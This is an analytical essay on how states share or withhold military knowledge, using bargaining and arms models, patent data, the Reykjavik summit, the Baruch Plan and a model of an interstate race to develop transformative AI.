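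The comparison with Germany has another weakness. Germany before 1914 already had Krupp's steelworks and a superb chemical industry, which it used to make better armour and shells. China in the 1990s had nothing comparable in aerospace. The contrast might therefore come more from differences between the countries than from differences between the weapons. Gilli and Gilli's best answer is probably Japan, which in the 1980s and 1990s was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Its F-2 fighter was still no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much to produce.

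### Does second place count?

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was behind the United States in stealth technology but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that being second may be worth little when an aircraft has to hide from the best radar in the world, because small defects can give it away. They added that stealth had spread very slowly, even though a Soviet physicist had published an explanation in 1962 of how to reduce radar reflections.

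Their reply works for a war between China and the United States, but less well for a war between China and one of its neighbours, most of which have weaker air defences. An aircraft that American radar can find may still greatly improve China's chance of defeating a neighbour. The probability p refers to a particular pair of states, so an imperfect copy can shift power a lot in one relationship and hardly at all in another.

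Another objection is that copying trains engineers. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* points to the wide range of military aircraft that China has developed since the 1990s and argues that even the copies and upgrades gave its engineers valuable experience. Yang Wei, who designed the J-20, had earlier led the development of one fighter and worked on another. If this is right, absorptive capacity grows with use, and making a disappointing copy may help engineers make a good one later. Gilli and Gilli deny only that China can catch up quickly and cheaply, not that it could eventually do so.

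According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force analysis found that China attributes American success with stealth to advanced technology, when it came from treating stealth as one part of a wider way of fighting in the air. The Air Force is not a neutral judge of its main rival, but the finding is consistent with the idea that documents often leave out the most important knowledge. Some knowledge is also available only to a state that already has the object. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) says that Chinese and Russian engineers can measure how much radar energy an aircraft reflects but, unlike the United States, have no proven stealth aircraft of their own to test their radars against.

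### What the recipient has to pay

Non-rivalry means only that the giver can still use a design after sharing it. The recipient may need years of work and billions of dollars before it can use the design.

Low absorptive capacity can reduce the risk of preventive war by slowing a shift in power. A shift that would cause a war if it came all at once may not cause one if it is gradual. Farley noted in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that much of the debate about the balance between China and the United States had assumed that military technology spreads fairly smoothly. If it spreads slowly and with setbacks, a leading state has more time to adjust and less reason to attack early.

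The protection is uneven, though, because a state that already has machine tools, test sites and experienced engineers may need only one missing document to become stronger very quickly. A declining state therefore has to know how much its rival can absorb as well as what the rival has obtained. Specialists who studied the J-20 for years still disagreed about this.

Teaching can also carry risks for the giver. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) examines American decisions about whether to help other nuclear powers with devices that prevent accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons. Nobody gains from a rival's nuclear accident, and in 1961–63 the United States shared basic methods with the Soviet Union. In other cases it withheld more complex methods, because explaining them would have required close contact between the two sides' experts, which could have revealed secrets. A general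 principle can go into a speech or a short paper, but it is difficult to explain how to fit a sophisticated lock inside a warhead without discussing the warhead itself.

So although a state keeps the knowledge it shares, it may share more than it intended. The contact involved in sharing also depends on political relations. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how nuclear cooperation between the two countries followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. The two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, and it hosted a meeting of experts from both countries in July 2026. By then, strategic competition had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that helped arrange the meeting.

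## The giver keeps what it gives

Because a state keeps the knowledge it shares, it loses less by sharing knowledge than by ceding land, though the difference is smaller than one might expect.

### Ceding and sharing compared

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war, p, equals its share of the two sides' total capability. A state with 3 units of capability facing a rival with 1 has p = 0.75. If the units are knowledge, assume the stronger state knows everything its rival knows and more.

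| The stronger state gives | If the units are land | If the units are knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 against 1, p = 0.75 | 3 against 1, p = 0.75 |
| One unit | 2 against 2, p = 0.5 | 3 against 2, p = 0.6 |
| Two units | 1 against 3, p = 0.25 | 3 against 3, p = 0.5 |
| Three units | 0 against 4, p = 0 | It has nothing more to share |

More generally, let the giver start with a units and the recipient with b. Ceding s units lowers the giver's chance of winning by s/(a+b). Sharing s units lowers it by

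**[s/(a+b)] × [a/(a+b+s)].**

The second bracket is the giver's chance of winning after it has shared. In the example, sharing one unit lowers the giver's chance by 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. Sharing cannot push that chance below 0.5, so it always lowers it by at least half as much as ceding the same amount would. A state far ahead of its rival loses almost as much by sharing as by ceding. With 9 units against 1, its chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 if it ceded a unit and to about 0.82 if it shared one.

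The floor under the giver's power probably matters more than the saving. In Fearon's simplest territorial case, demands continue until the threatened state has no land left, but demands for knowledge end at parity because the giver then has nothing left to teach. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, war is worth 6.5 to a state with p = 0.75 and 4 at parity, so the state can still threaten to fight if its rival asks for too much.

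Even so, a state may fight before it reaches the floor. Under the inequality for preventive war, a state with a 0.75 chance of winning would rather fight than let that chance drop below about 0.711 in a single period, even if its rival gave it the entire current prize in return. It could therefore share at most about 0.22 of a unit in one period, or cede about 0.16, both well short of a full unit.

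The giver's floor is parity only if the two sides are otherwise equal. As in Romer's disk drive example, a design is worth more to an owner with more factories. If the giver has two factories and the recipient has three, sharing every design leaves the giver with a 0.4 chance of winning.

### The limit at parity

Keeping the knowledge it shares helps a state less when it is the rising state that makes the concessions. To avoid a preventive war, the rising state has to keep its rival from becoming much weaker. Chadefaux proved that it can always do so if the two sides can bargain over every source of power. A rising naval power, for example, can scrap ships or hand them over until its rival feels safe. But a state that teaches its rival everything it knows keeps that knowledge, so the two end up equal and it has nothing more to offer.

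At parity p' is 0.5, so in the running example the declining state fights if p − 0.9p' is more than 0.11, or equivalently if p is more than 0.56. Sharing everything therefore prevents war only if the declining state's initial chance of winning is 0.56 or less.

Suppose a declining state leads its rival by 3 units to 2 but expects the rival to reach 6. Without a transfer, its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.33. If the rival's six units are ships, the rival can hand over two, which would put the declining state ahead by 5 to 4 and give it a 0.556 chance of winning, high enough to keep the peace. If the units are knowledge, the rival keeps what it shares, so even sharing everything would only bring the two states level at 6, and the declining state would still fight.

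The figure of 0.56 comes from the version of the model in which war occurs most easily. Under Powell's stricter condition, sharing everything would satisfy a declining state that starts as high as 0.74. Greater patience lowers the limit, which falls to 0.506 if δ is 0.99 and the loss from war is still a tenth of the whole stream of prizes.

Sharing knowledge therefore works well between evenly matched states. If one of them is about to make a discovery, sharing it completely removes the shift in power. But sharing does little to reassure a leading state that is about to be overtaken, which is the state most often suspected of wanting a preventive war.

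The exception is a leader that is ahead because it has more factories. A rival can restore that leader's lead by sharing an invention. With three factories against two, the leader has a 0.6 chance of winning. If the rival alone has an invention that doubles what its factories can do, the leader's chance falls to 0.43, but it returns to 0.6 once both sides have the invention. The limit at parity is a problem for leaders whose advantage is knowledge.

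### Why sharing can make both sides arm

A government that learns a better way of making things has to decide how much of the gain to spend on weapons, and its rival will respond. The discussion so far has left out these decisions by treating capability as if it automatically became military strength. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, modelled them for two countries, a technology leader and a laggard.

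The two countries have equal amounts of labour. Each country's technology, α, determines how productive that labour is, equally for weapons and consumer goods. In the first stage the leader announces whether it will share its technology and the laggard announces whether it will accept. The transfer happens only if both agree. In the second stage the two countries decide at the same time how much to spend on arms.

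After that there is peace with probability σ, in which case each country consumes what it has produced and the arms turn out to be useless. Otherwise there is a conflict over the combined output, and each side gets a share equal to its share of the arms. If G is a country's spending on arms and X = α − G is its output of consumer goods, the leader can expect

**U₁ = (1−σ) × [G₁/(G₁+G₂)] × (X₁+X₂) + σX₁.**

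Each side arms until a little more spending would gain it no more in the conflict than it costs in lost output. The leader's best reply to its rival's arms is

**G₁ = √[(1−σ)G₂(α₁+α₂)] − G₂.**

The laggard's best reply has the same form, but it cannot spend more than it has. If both countries can afford their best replies, they arm equally:

**G₁ = G₂ = (1−σ)(α₁+α₂)/4.**

A transfer raises α₂, so both countries arm more. With better technology the laggard can produce more, which leaves more for the two sides to fight over and makes each weapon more valuable, while making a weapon still means giving up one unit of consumer goods. A laggard without enough resources to reach this level of arms puts everything it has into them, so any gain from better technology also goes into weapons.

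To see what this does to the leader, let its technology be 1 and let conflict be certain, so that σ = 0. A laggard with technology a can afford its best reply only if a is at least ⅓. Above that level each country ends up with (1+a)/4. Below it, the laggard's arms equal a and the two sides' arms together come to √[a(1+a)]. The leader's share of the arms is then 1 − √[a/(1+a)], and multiplying this by the output that remains gives

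**U₁ = (√(1+a) − √a)².**

| Laggard's technology | Leader's arms | Laggard's arms | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The leader's payoff is close to 1 when the laggard has almost no technology, falls to 1/3 when the laggard reaches 1/3, and rises to 1/2 at parity. The leader also gets 1/2 when the laggard is at 1/8, so it refuses to share with any laggard below that point, even though the laggard would always accept.

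Power becomes equal long before knowledge does. In the simple comparison, a state with a third of its rival's capability had one chance in four of winning. Here such a state matches its rival's arms, because it spends everything on them while the leader also produces consumer goods. Once both countries have the leader's technology, they could produce 2 units between them, but they spend half of that on arms. The 1 unit they consume is no more than the leader consumed alone when its rival had almost nothing.

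A leader that faces a laggard at 1/4 raises its own payoff from 0.38 to 0.5 by sharing everything, but it loses by sharing a little. It gains only if the transfer lifts the laggard above about 0.53. The leader would therefore refuse small transfers, whereas small slices kept the peace in the territorial model. This model has only one period, however, so it cannot show how a long series of small transfers would turn out.

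Low absorptive capacity makes a rising state less alarming, but here it also makes the leader less willing to share. If the laggard can reach only half the leader's level, the leader refuses to share when the laggard's level is below about 0.26, instead of 1/8. If the laggard can reach no more than a third, the leader never shares. Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap, because the countries furthest behind are the most likely to stay there. More security makes the leader more willing to share. With an even chance of peace, it refuses only when the laggard's level is below about 1/20.

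### How far to trust the model

No real country spends everything it has on arms, so Camacho and colleagues also consider a version with diminishing returns to producing consumer goods. The laggard then always produces both arms and consumer goods. The leader still loses when a very backward laggard improves a little, and if returns diminish strongly enough, it may lose from any improvement. The leader may therefore refuse to share even when the laggard doesn't spend everything on arms.

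In a different extension, the leader always shares its knowledge if the laggard has more than three times the leader's labour. The leader can then put all its own resources into arms and live on what it takes from the laggard's much larger output. It is harder to believe that a small, advanced country would teach a giant neighbour everything it knows for this reason.

The kind of knowledge also matters. If the laggard improves only its weapons technology, the two sides together arm more and the leader always loses. An earlier version, *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022), also covers technology that is useful only for consumer goods. A laggard that receives this technology gives up more consumer goods when it moves labour into weapons, so it arms less, and the two countries' total spending on arms falls. The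 leader is willing to share, but the laggard may refuse. The transfer gives the leader more to seize, so the leader arms more, and the laggard can lose more from this than it gains from the technology.

A government that wants to help a rival without having more to fear from it should therefore share knowledge that has no military use. Much valuable knowledge has both civilian and military uses, which is why governments argue about exports of machine tools and computer chips.

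### Patents and sanctions

To test the theory, Camacho and colleagues used patents that inventors in one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018. They treated sanctions as a sign that two countries might come into conflict. They classed countries in the top half of the world distribution of patents as leaders and the rest as laggards. They also controlled for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for changes in each country from year to year.

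| Influence on the number of patents | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions between any two countries | −0.029 | 0.034 |
| Flow from a leader to a laggard | −0.289 | 0.146 |
| Same flow under sanctions, by size of the technological gap | −0.096 | 0.018 |
| Same flow under sanctions, by the laggard's own patents | 0.232 | 0.045 |

Sanctions alone made no clear difference. Where they affected a flow from a leader to a laggard, doubling the gap was associated with about 6 per cent fewer patents, and doubling the laggard's own patents with about 17 per cent more. Both results have the predicted sign, if a country's patents measure how well it can absorb technology.

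Some results are weaker than others. The estimate for the gap was only −0.012 and barely significant until the equation also included the laggard's own patents. The estimate for those patents was no longer statistically significant in a comparison of the top and bottom quarters of countries.

Patents are also an odd proxy for the knowledge that worries governments, because patents are public and weapons laboratories keep their best ideas secret. A company usually takes out a patent abroad because it hopes to sell something there, and Camacho and colleagues cite research that links foreign patents to expected trade. If sanctions hurt expected sales, companies may stop applying even though no government has refused to share. The data also don't separate civilian from military technology. The theory predicts refusals by laggards for civilian technology and by leaders for military technology,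 under roughly the same conditions, so a fall in patents cannot show who refused.

### When the chance of war is a choice

Because σ is fixed in this model, a transfer can lead both countries to arm heavily without changing the likelihood of conflict. The model therefore predicts how much states will arm and when they will refuse to share, but not when they will go to war.

In *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) let two countries choose between war and peace, and asked whether a gift of resources, a rival good, could make peace last. Each country decides at the same moment how much to arm and whether to attack. Two countries that expect peace have no reason to arm, but being unarmed tempts one of them to arm secretly and seize everything. The temptation is stronger for the poorer country, which has less to lose.

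Suppose the countries have 100 units of resources between them, split 70 to 30. All of their output can be seized, and war destroys 60 per cent of it. By arming slightly while its rival has no weapons, the poorer country could take nearly 40 units, more than the 30 it already has. If the richer country gives it 12 units beforehand, the split becomes 58 to 42 and the poorer country no longer gains by attacking. The richer country is far better off with 58 units than it would be in a war, where each country would spend 25 units on arms and expect to end up with only 10.

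If war destroyed less than half of the output, no transfer would be enough to keep the peace, because either side would gain from a surprise attack even after an equal split. Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that transfers help only when some fairly even division of resources would have kept the peace without them.

Camacho and colleagues contrast these gifts with transfers of technology, which also make the two sides more equal but lead both to arm more. The contrast depends partly on their assumption that the chance of conflict is fixed. In the example with 70 and 30 units, the richer country could instead teach the poorer one enough to raise its output from 30 to 47. The poorer country could then seize at most 40 per cent of the combined 117, or 46.8, so it would prefer to keep its own 47. The richer country would still have its 70.

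On these assumptions, sharing knowledge keeps the peace and leaves the giver no worse off, if the knowledge is easy to pass on. But the threat here is that a poor country might attack a rich one. A strong country that fears being overtaken is a different problem, because it wants more than parity.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share some of America's most advanced military technology with the Soviet Union. It came from the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on weapons that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders worried that the United States might one day strike first and use these defences to stop the remaining Soviet missiles, which would have shifted power heavily towards the United States. But each country could already destroy the other, so a shield that both possessed would have kept them roughly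 equal. If sharing a technology takes little from the giver, this was a good opportunity to share one.

Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of 11 October, Reagan proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as the two countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously. He said the United States would not give his country oil drilling equipment or "even milk factories", and that giving away the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

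The next morning Reagan made a better argument, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for 12 October. He said the United States would share the results of its research out of self-interest, because technology that everyone had would threaten no one. Appealing to self-interest is the right kind of answer to a commitment problem, but the United States would have had to share after building a working shield, when it also had the most to gain from being the only country with one.

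American officials had already found that sharing the defence might be risky. At a White House meeting in June, Reagan had described a plan to invite the Soviets to watch tests and later make the defence available to them and to the world, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1986), written by the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Jay Keyworth, the president's science adviser, had suggested that the two countries share control of the defences in space. In July the national security adviser, Poindexter, told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that an official study had found that this could, depending on the details, let the Soviet Union secretly get around the system or teach it how to build countermeasures.

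Such a leak would undo the advantage of sharing knowledge over ceding land. Suppose the giver has 3 units of strength and the recipient has 1, and a lesson both adds one unit to the recipient's strength and shows it how to defeat one of the giver's three. The balance becomes 2 against 2, just as if the giver had ceded land. A second such lesson would leave the giver weaker than the recipient. Knowledge that depends on secrecy is therefore non-rival in use, because the giver keeps the design, but partly rival in military value, because the design no longer works as well.

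The study rejected only Keyworth's scheme, and officials planned to look at others, from sharing research results to sharing the technology of a whole system. But Poindexter said that any scheme had to resist countermeasures, protect American intelligence sources and be consistent with American policy on technology transfer. The last requirement was awkward for Reagan, because Gorbachev pointed to the same policy when he brought up the drilling equipment.

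Reykjavik is weak evidence on whether a more convincing offer would have worked. Gorbachev also said that the programme did not worry him militarily and that the Soviet Union would find a different answer to it. The talks broke down, according to The Nation's *October 11, 1986*, because Gorbachev insisted on confining the research to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. Reagan said in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986) that the American offer to eliminate all ballistic missiles by 1996 was still open.

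Gorbachev still had good reason to doubt that the United States would share its missile shield. He could not observe what it would do with a shield it had not yet built, so he judged the promise by what it was already refusing to sell, including drilling equipment. Selling that equipment would have been a much smaller concession than sharing the shield, and it would have given him some reason to believe the promise.

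## A transfer of knowledge cannot be recalled

If Reagan had kept his promise and given the Soviet Union a working missile shield, Gorbachev would no longer have needed to trust him to share it, because the United States could not have made Soviet engineers forget how it worked. But the United States would have had to trust Gorbachev to keep any promise he had made in return, since it could no longer threaten to withhold that knowledge.

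Even a single fact can be hard to withdraw once it has been published. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, caused by by-products that interfere with the nuclear reaction. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, cut the passage from the second edition. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the Soviet government noticed the cut when it compared the two editions, and that the information may have helped its own bomb programme.

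### How recall protects a promise

Suppose a state lends its rival machines that are worth 1 a year to the rival, which promises in return not to build a certain weapon. If the rival breaks the promise this year, it loses the machines from next year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that loss is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total, so the rival keeps the promise unless the weapon is worth more than 9. If the state instead sends drawings, also worth 1 a year, the rival can build the weapon and keep the drawings, so even a small gain from the weapon is enough to make it break the promise.

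The recipient is safer with the drawings than with borrowed machines, because a lender can threaten to recall the machines during a dispute. An irreversible transfer is especially useful when the rising state is the giver. In the earlier example of a leading state with more factories, the rival could restore that state's lead by sharing its invention. If the rival only lends machines that embody the invention, it can recall them once it is ready to demand more. The leading state will foresee this and fight now. If the rival instead teaches the leading state to build the machines, it cannot take the knowledge back, so the leading state no longer has this reason to fight.

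When a declining state transfers knowledge to a rising one, the deal is more dangerous because the transfer is permanent. The declining state gives up part of its advantage and gets only a promise in return, which the rising state may have good reason to break.

### Keeping something back

The giver can recover some leverage by sharing its knowledge in parts. Suppose it divides the drawings into ten parts, each worth 0.1 a year, and hands over one a year. After the first delivery, the recipient still has about 5.5 to lose by breaking its promise. After the eighth, it has only 1.7 to lose, so a recipient that values the weapon at 2 will then build it.

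A giver that expects this has no reason to make the eighth delivery. But the seventh is then the last, so the recipient will break its promise after that one, and the giver has no reason to make it either. The same reasoning applies back to the first delivery, so the deal never starts.

The deal can work if the giver keeps discovering new things to share. If a new part worth 0.1 a year arrives every year forever, the recipient always has 9 to lose, as much as with the borrowed machines. The deal can also work if the flow will eventually end, as long as nobody knows which delivery will be the last. If the flow has a 4 per cent chance of ending each year, the recipient still has about 6.4 to lose.

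### A deal to stay out of a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a deal. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not building bombs. In the model, two states compete to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its first owner a lasting advantage. One state starts with more discoveries than the other, and the difference is called the gap.

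In each round, both states decide whether to do research, at a cost of 1. A state that does research may make a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery at the frontier has some chance of being the breakthrough, which ends the race. At the end of a round, the state with more knowledge can share as much of its lead as it likes.

An ordinary discovery produces a fixed benefit in every later round. The two states split the benefit if both have made or received the discovery. If only one has the discovery, it gets the whole benefit. After the breakthrough, the winner receives a further benefit in every round and the loser suffers a penalty.

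Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes an ordinary discovery, it shares one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, the deal ends permanently and each state returns to whatever research suits it. The deal lasts only if this threat deters both states from breaking it.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it is enough only when the gap is exactly 2. The example uses these values:

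| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, δ | 0.95 |
| Chance that a round of research produces a discovery, ν | 0.4 |
| Chance that a new discovery is the breakthrough, θ | 0.1 |
| Expected harm to each state from accidents, per round of one state's research | 0.25 |
| Benefit of an ordinary discovery per round, α | 0.9 |
| Winner's benefit per round, τ | 1 |
| Loser's penalty per round, κ | 4 |

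If the laggard catches up by one discovery, it gains 0.45 in every later round, which is worth 8.55 today. A round of research costs 1.25 in total and gives it a 40 per cent chance of this gain, which is worth 3.42, so without a deal it will do research no matter how far behind it is. The deal gives it nearly the same flow of discoveries for nothing, but it has to give up its chance of making the breakthrough first, and at a gap of 1 that chance is too valuable to give up.

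The leader is also tempted to withhold a discovery, because doing so keeps the gap one step wider, which is worth 8.55 to it as well. When the gap is 2, the danger of losing the race outweighs this temptation, so it keeps sharing. When the gap is 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to stop.

Stafford and Trager found that this pattern, in which the gap must be neither too small nor too large, arises when discoveries come often, each is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and winning matters a great deal. Lowering the stakes can prevent a deal: if the loser's penalty falls from 4 to 1, the leader fears a race so little that it won't share at any gap. The leader shares more readily when accidents would do great harm, and may then share even with a laggard that is hopelessly behind, just to stop it from doing dangerous research.

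### Why money may not work

The leader could offer the laggard money instead of discoveries. A single large payment has the same weakness as handing over all the drawings at once, because the laggard can keep the money and continue to race.

Regular payments have a different problem, which is that the leader keeps moving ahead while it pays the laggard to do nothing. If the laggard would eventually fall too far behind to bother racing, the leader will stop paying at that point. The laggard knows this and would start racing just before then. The leader therefore has no reason to pay in the round before that, and the same reasoning rules out payment in every earlier round. Shared discoveries avoid this by keeping the laggard close enough to return to the race.

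Payments can still work when discoveries are rare, because a leader that would stop paying after one more discovery may go on paying for many rounds. In some cases payments work where sharing knowledge fails. Stafford and Trager found that sharing has the advantage when ordinary progress is fast and the breakthrough is probably far off.

They also tested what happens when one side cannot see what the other is doing. A laggard that can do research in secret will sometimes cheat, but not if accidents are harmful enough or the breakthrough is far enough away. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can instead agree to one transfer every fixed number of rounds. This deal may collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard will think it is cheating.

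The states in this model can race but not fight, but their payoffs give a rough idea of whether a laggard would want to fight. In the example with a gap of 2, the discoveries the laggard can expect to receive are worth about 35 to it today. The leader's eventual victory lowers its payoff by about 34.5, and accidents lower it by another 2.8. The laggard is therefore only about 2.4 worse off than if all research stopped, which is a weak reason to start a war to stop the research. If the loser's penalty were 8 instead of 4, the laggard would be about 37 worse off. Higher stakes make the leader more willing to share, but they also give the laggard a much stronger reason to attack before the leader wins.

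Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Many of them objected to a treaty that let five powers keep their bombs, and accepted it only after the drafters added guarantees of help with civilian nuclear energy. A supplier can stop sending fuel and equipment to a state that breaks its promise, but it cannot withdraw the training it has given. By 2004, at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice, according to a United Nations report that Stafford and Trager quote.

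Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most recipients of civilian nuclear help have kept their promise not to build them, though alliances and other pressures surely contributed. The statistical evidence is mixed. States that receive civilian nuclear help seem more likely to seek weapons, while states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty seem less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still disagree about whether the arrangement has done more harm than good.

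### When a rising state wants to give knowledge up

A rising state may be willing to weaken itself to avoid a preventive war. But even if it scraps its ships, it will still know how to build them. Chadefaux accepts this, but replies that knowledge produces power only in combination with material things, which a state can give up. Luxembourg, for example, has plenty of technology, but it will never be a military rival to Russia.

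He suggests that power might take the form

**M^a × I^(1−a),**

where M is a state's material capability, I is its immaterial capability and a measures how much the material part matters. A state could then reach any level of power by changing M alone. This is true, but the size of the cut depends heavily on a. To halve its power without touching I, a state has to reduce M to (½)^(1/a) of its original level.

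| Importance of material capability, a | Material capability left after halving power |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |

The state has to give up three-quarters of its material capability when a is 0.5, and all but about a thousandth when a is 0.1. No government would agree to this, especially if the same factories also support its civilian economy. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

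The formula may be too pessimistic about some weapons. In it, enough knowledge can make up for a shortage of materials, but nobody can build an atomic bomb without uranium or plutonium. If a weapon needs one scarce input, controlling that input may be enough to stop a state from building it. France and Germany did something similar in 1951, when they put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Germans still knew how to make guns, but an attempt to rearm would have been much harder to hide.

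A state that scraps its weapons but keeps its knowledge can build them again. Chadefaux notes that a fleet takes years to build and its crews take years to train, so after an agreement to scrap battleships, a rival would have plenty of warning of any rebuilding. Scrapping weapons that experienced engineers could replace in a few months would be much less reassuring.

### Who goes first: the Baruch Plan

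In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew this would not last. Advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Their proposal, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946), divides the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities.

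The advisers wanted the United States to release its knowledge in stages. Delegates at the United Nations would first receive enough theory to understand the proposal, but "almost nothing of know-how". The authority would receive practical information later, as it took over each kind of work, and research on weapons could come last. The first disclosures would give up little, because they covered only facts that were already public or that a committee of American scientists wanted to release eventually, even without a treaty.

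The advisers admitted that a state acting in bad faith could use these disclosures to speed up its own bomb programme, though they thought this might save it a year or so, or perhaps nothing. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have its plants and stockpiles, and its advantage would rest on "material things". Once the plan was in full operation, the plants would be spread across many countries. Any state that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others, which could then seize the plants on theirs. The advisers relied on this balance because nobody could take back the knowledge.

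On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in a speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how, but only after a system of control was working and states had agreed on punishments for violations. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Baruch warned that another country would probably need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but might need only 12 months if the basic information was widely known and that country seized one of the authority's plants.

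Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. The Soviet Union would retain its veto.

Each government wanted the other to take the greater risk first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, and no later agreement could have taken back what the Americans learned from it. Inspectors might also have learned where to aim an attack. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the state of its research and the size of its uranium reserves, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this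 sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have left after the early stages having given up very little.

Gromyko's sequence would have been just as hard for the Americans to accept. They would have lost their bombs within three months, before they could be sure that nobody else was building any. They would still have known how to make new ones, but rebuilding would have taken time, and the Soviet Union could have kept everything it learned from the exchange of information. The concern was real because Stalin had decided to copy the American method of making a bomb.

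Smaller steps might have reduced these risks. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, suggested exchanging information gradually while inspections began. But even under his plan the United States would have kept its bombs until the end, and the Soviet Union had none to trade for them.

The negotiations are a poor test of whether a better order would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would have failed for several other reasons, including the growing conflict over Europe and the widespread belief in Washington that the bomb was useful in diplomacy. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this does not mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty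 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

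## What force can and cannot do to knowledge

Before the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States could have tried to protect its nuclear monopoly by bombing Soviet laboratories and reactors. But the surviving physicists would have kept their knowledge and could have started again elsewhere. An attack on a weapons programme may therefore only delay it, whereas victory in Fearon's model of territory settles the matter because the winner takes all the land and keeps it.

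### What a delay is worth

Suppose a rival is about to finish a weapon that will make a state lose 0.1 in every period from now on. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, preventing the weapon forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 1.0, today. Delaying it by three periods avoids losses worth 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 today, or 0.271 in total. If the state loses 0.5 by attacking, the attack is worthwhile if it prevents the weapon forever but not if it delays it by three periods.

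More generally, if the weapon costs the state L per period, a delay of T periods is worth

**L(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ).**

| Length of delay | Value of the delay | Net gain from an attack that costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.100 | −0.400 |
| 3 periods | 0.271 | −0.229 |
| 7 periods | 0.522 | 0.022 |
| 10 periods | 0.651 | 0.151 |
| Forever | 1.000 | 0.500 |

If an attack means a loss of 0.5 for the attacker, it has to delay the weapon by about seven periods to be worthwhile. Attacking again every three periods doesn't help if each attack brings the same loss. Repeated attacks can make sense only if the later ones each bring a loss of less than 0.271, perhaps because the first one destroyed the rival's air defences.

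Patience greatly increases the difference in value between delaying the weapon and preventing it. If δ is 0.99, preventing it forever is worth 10, but a three-period delay is still worth only about 0.3.

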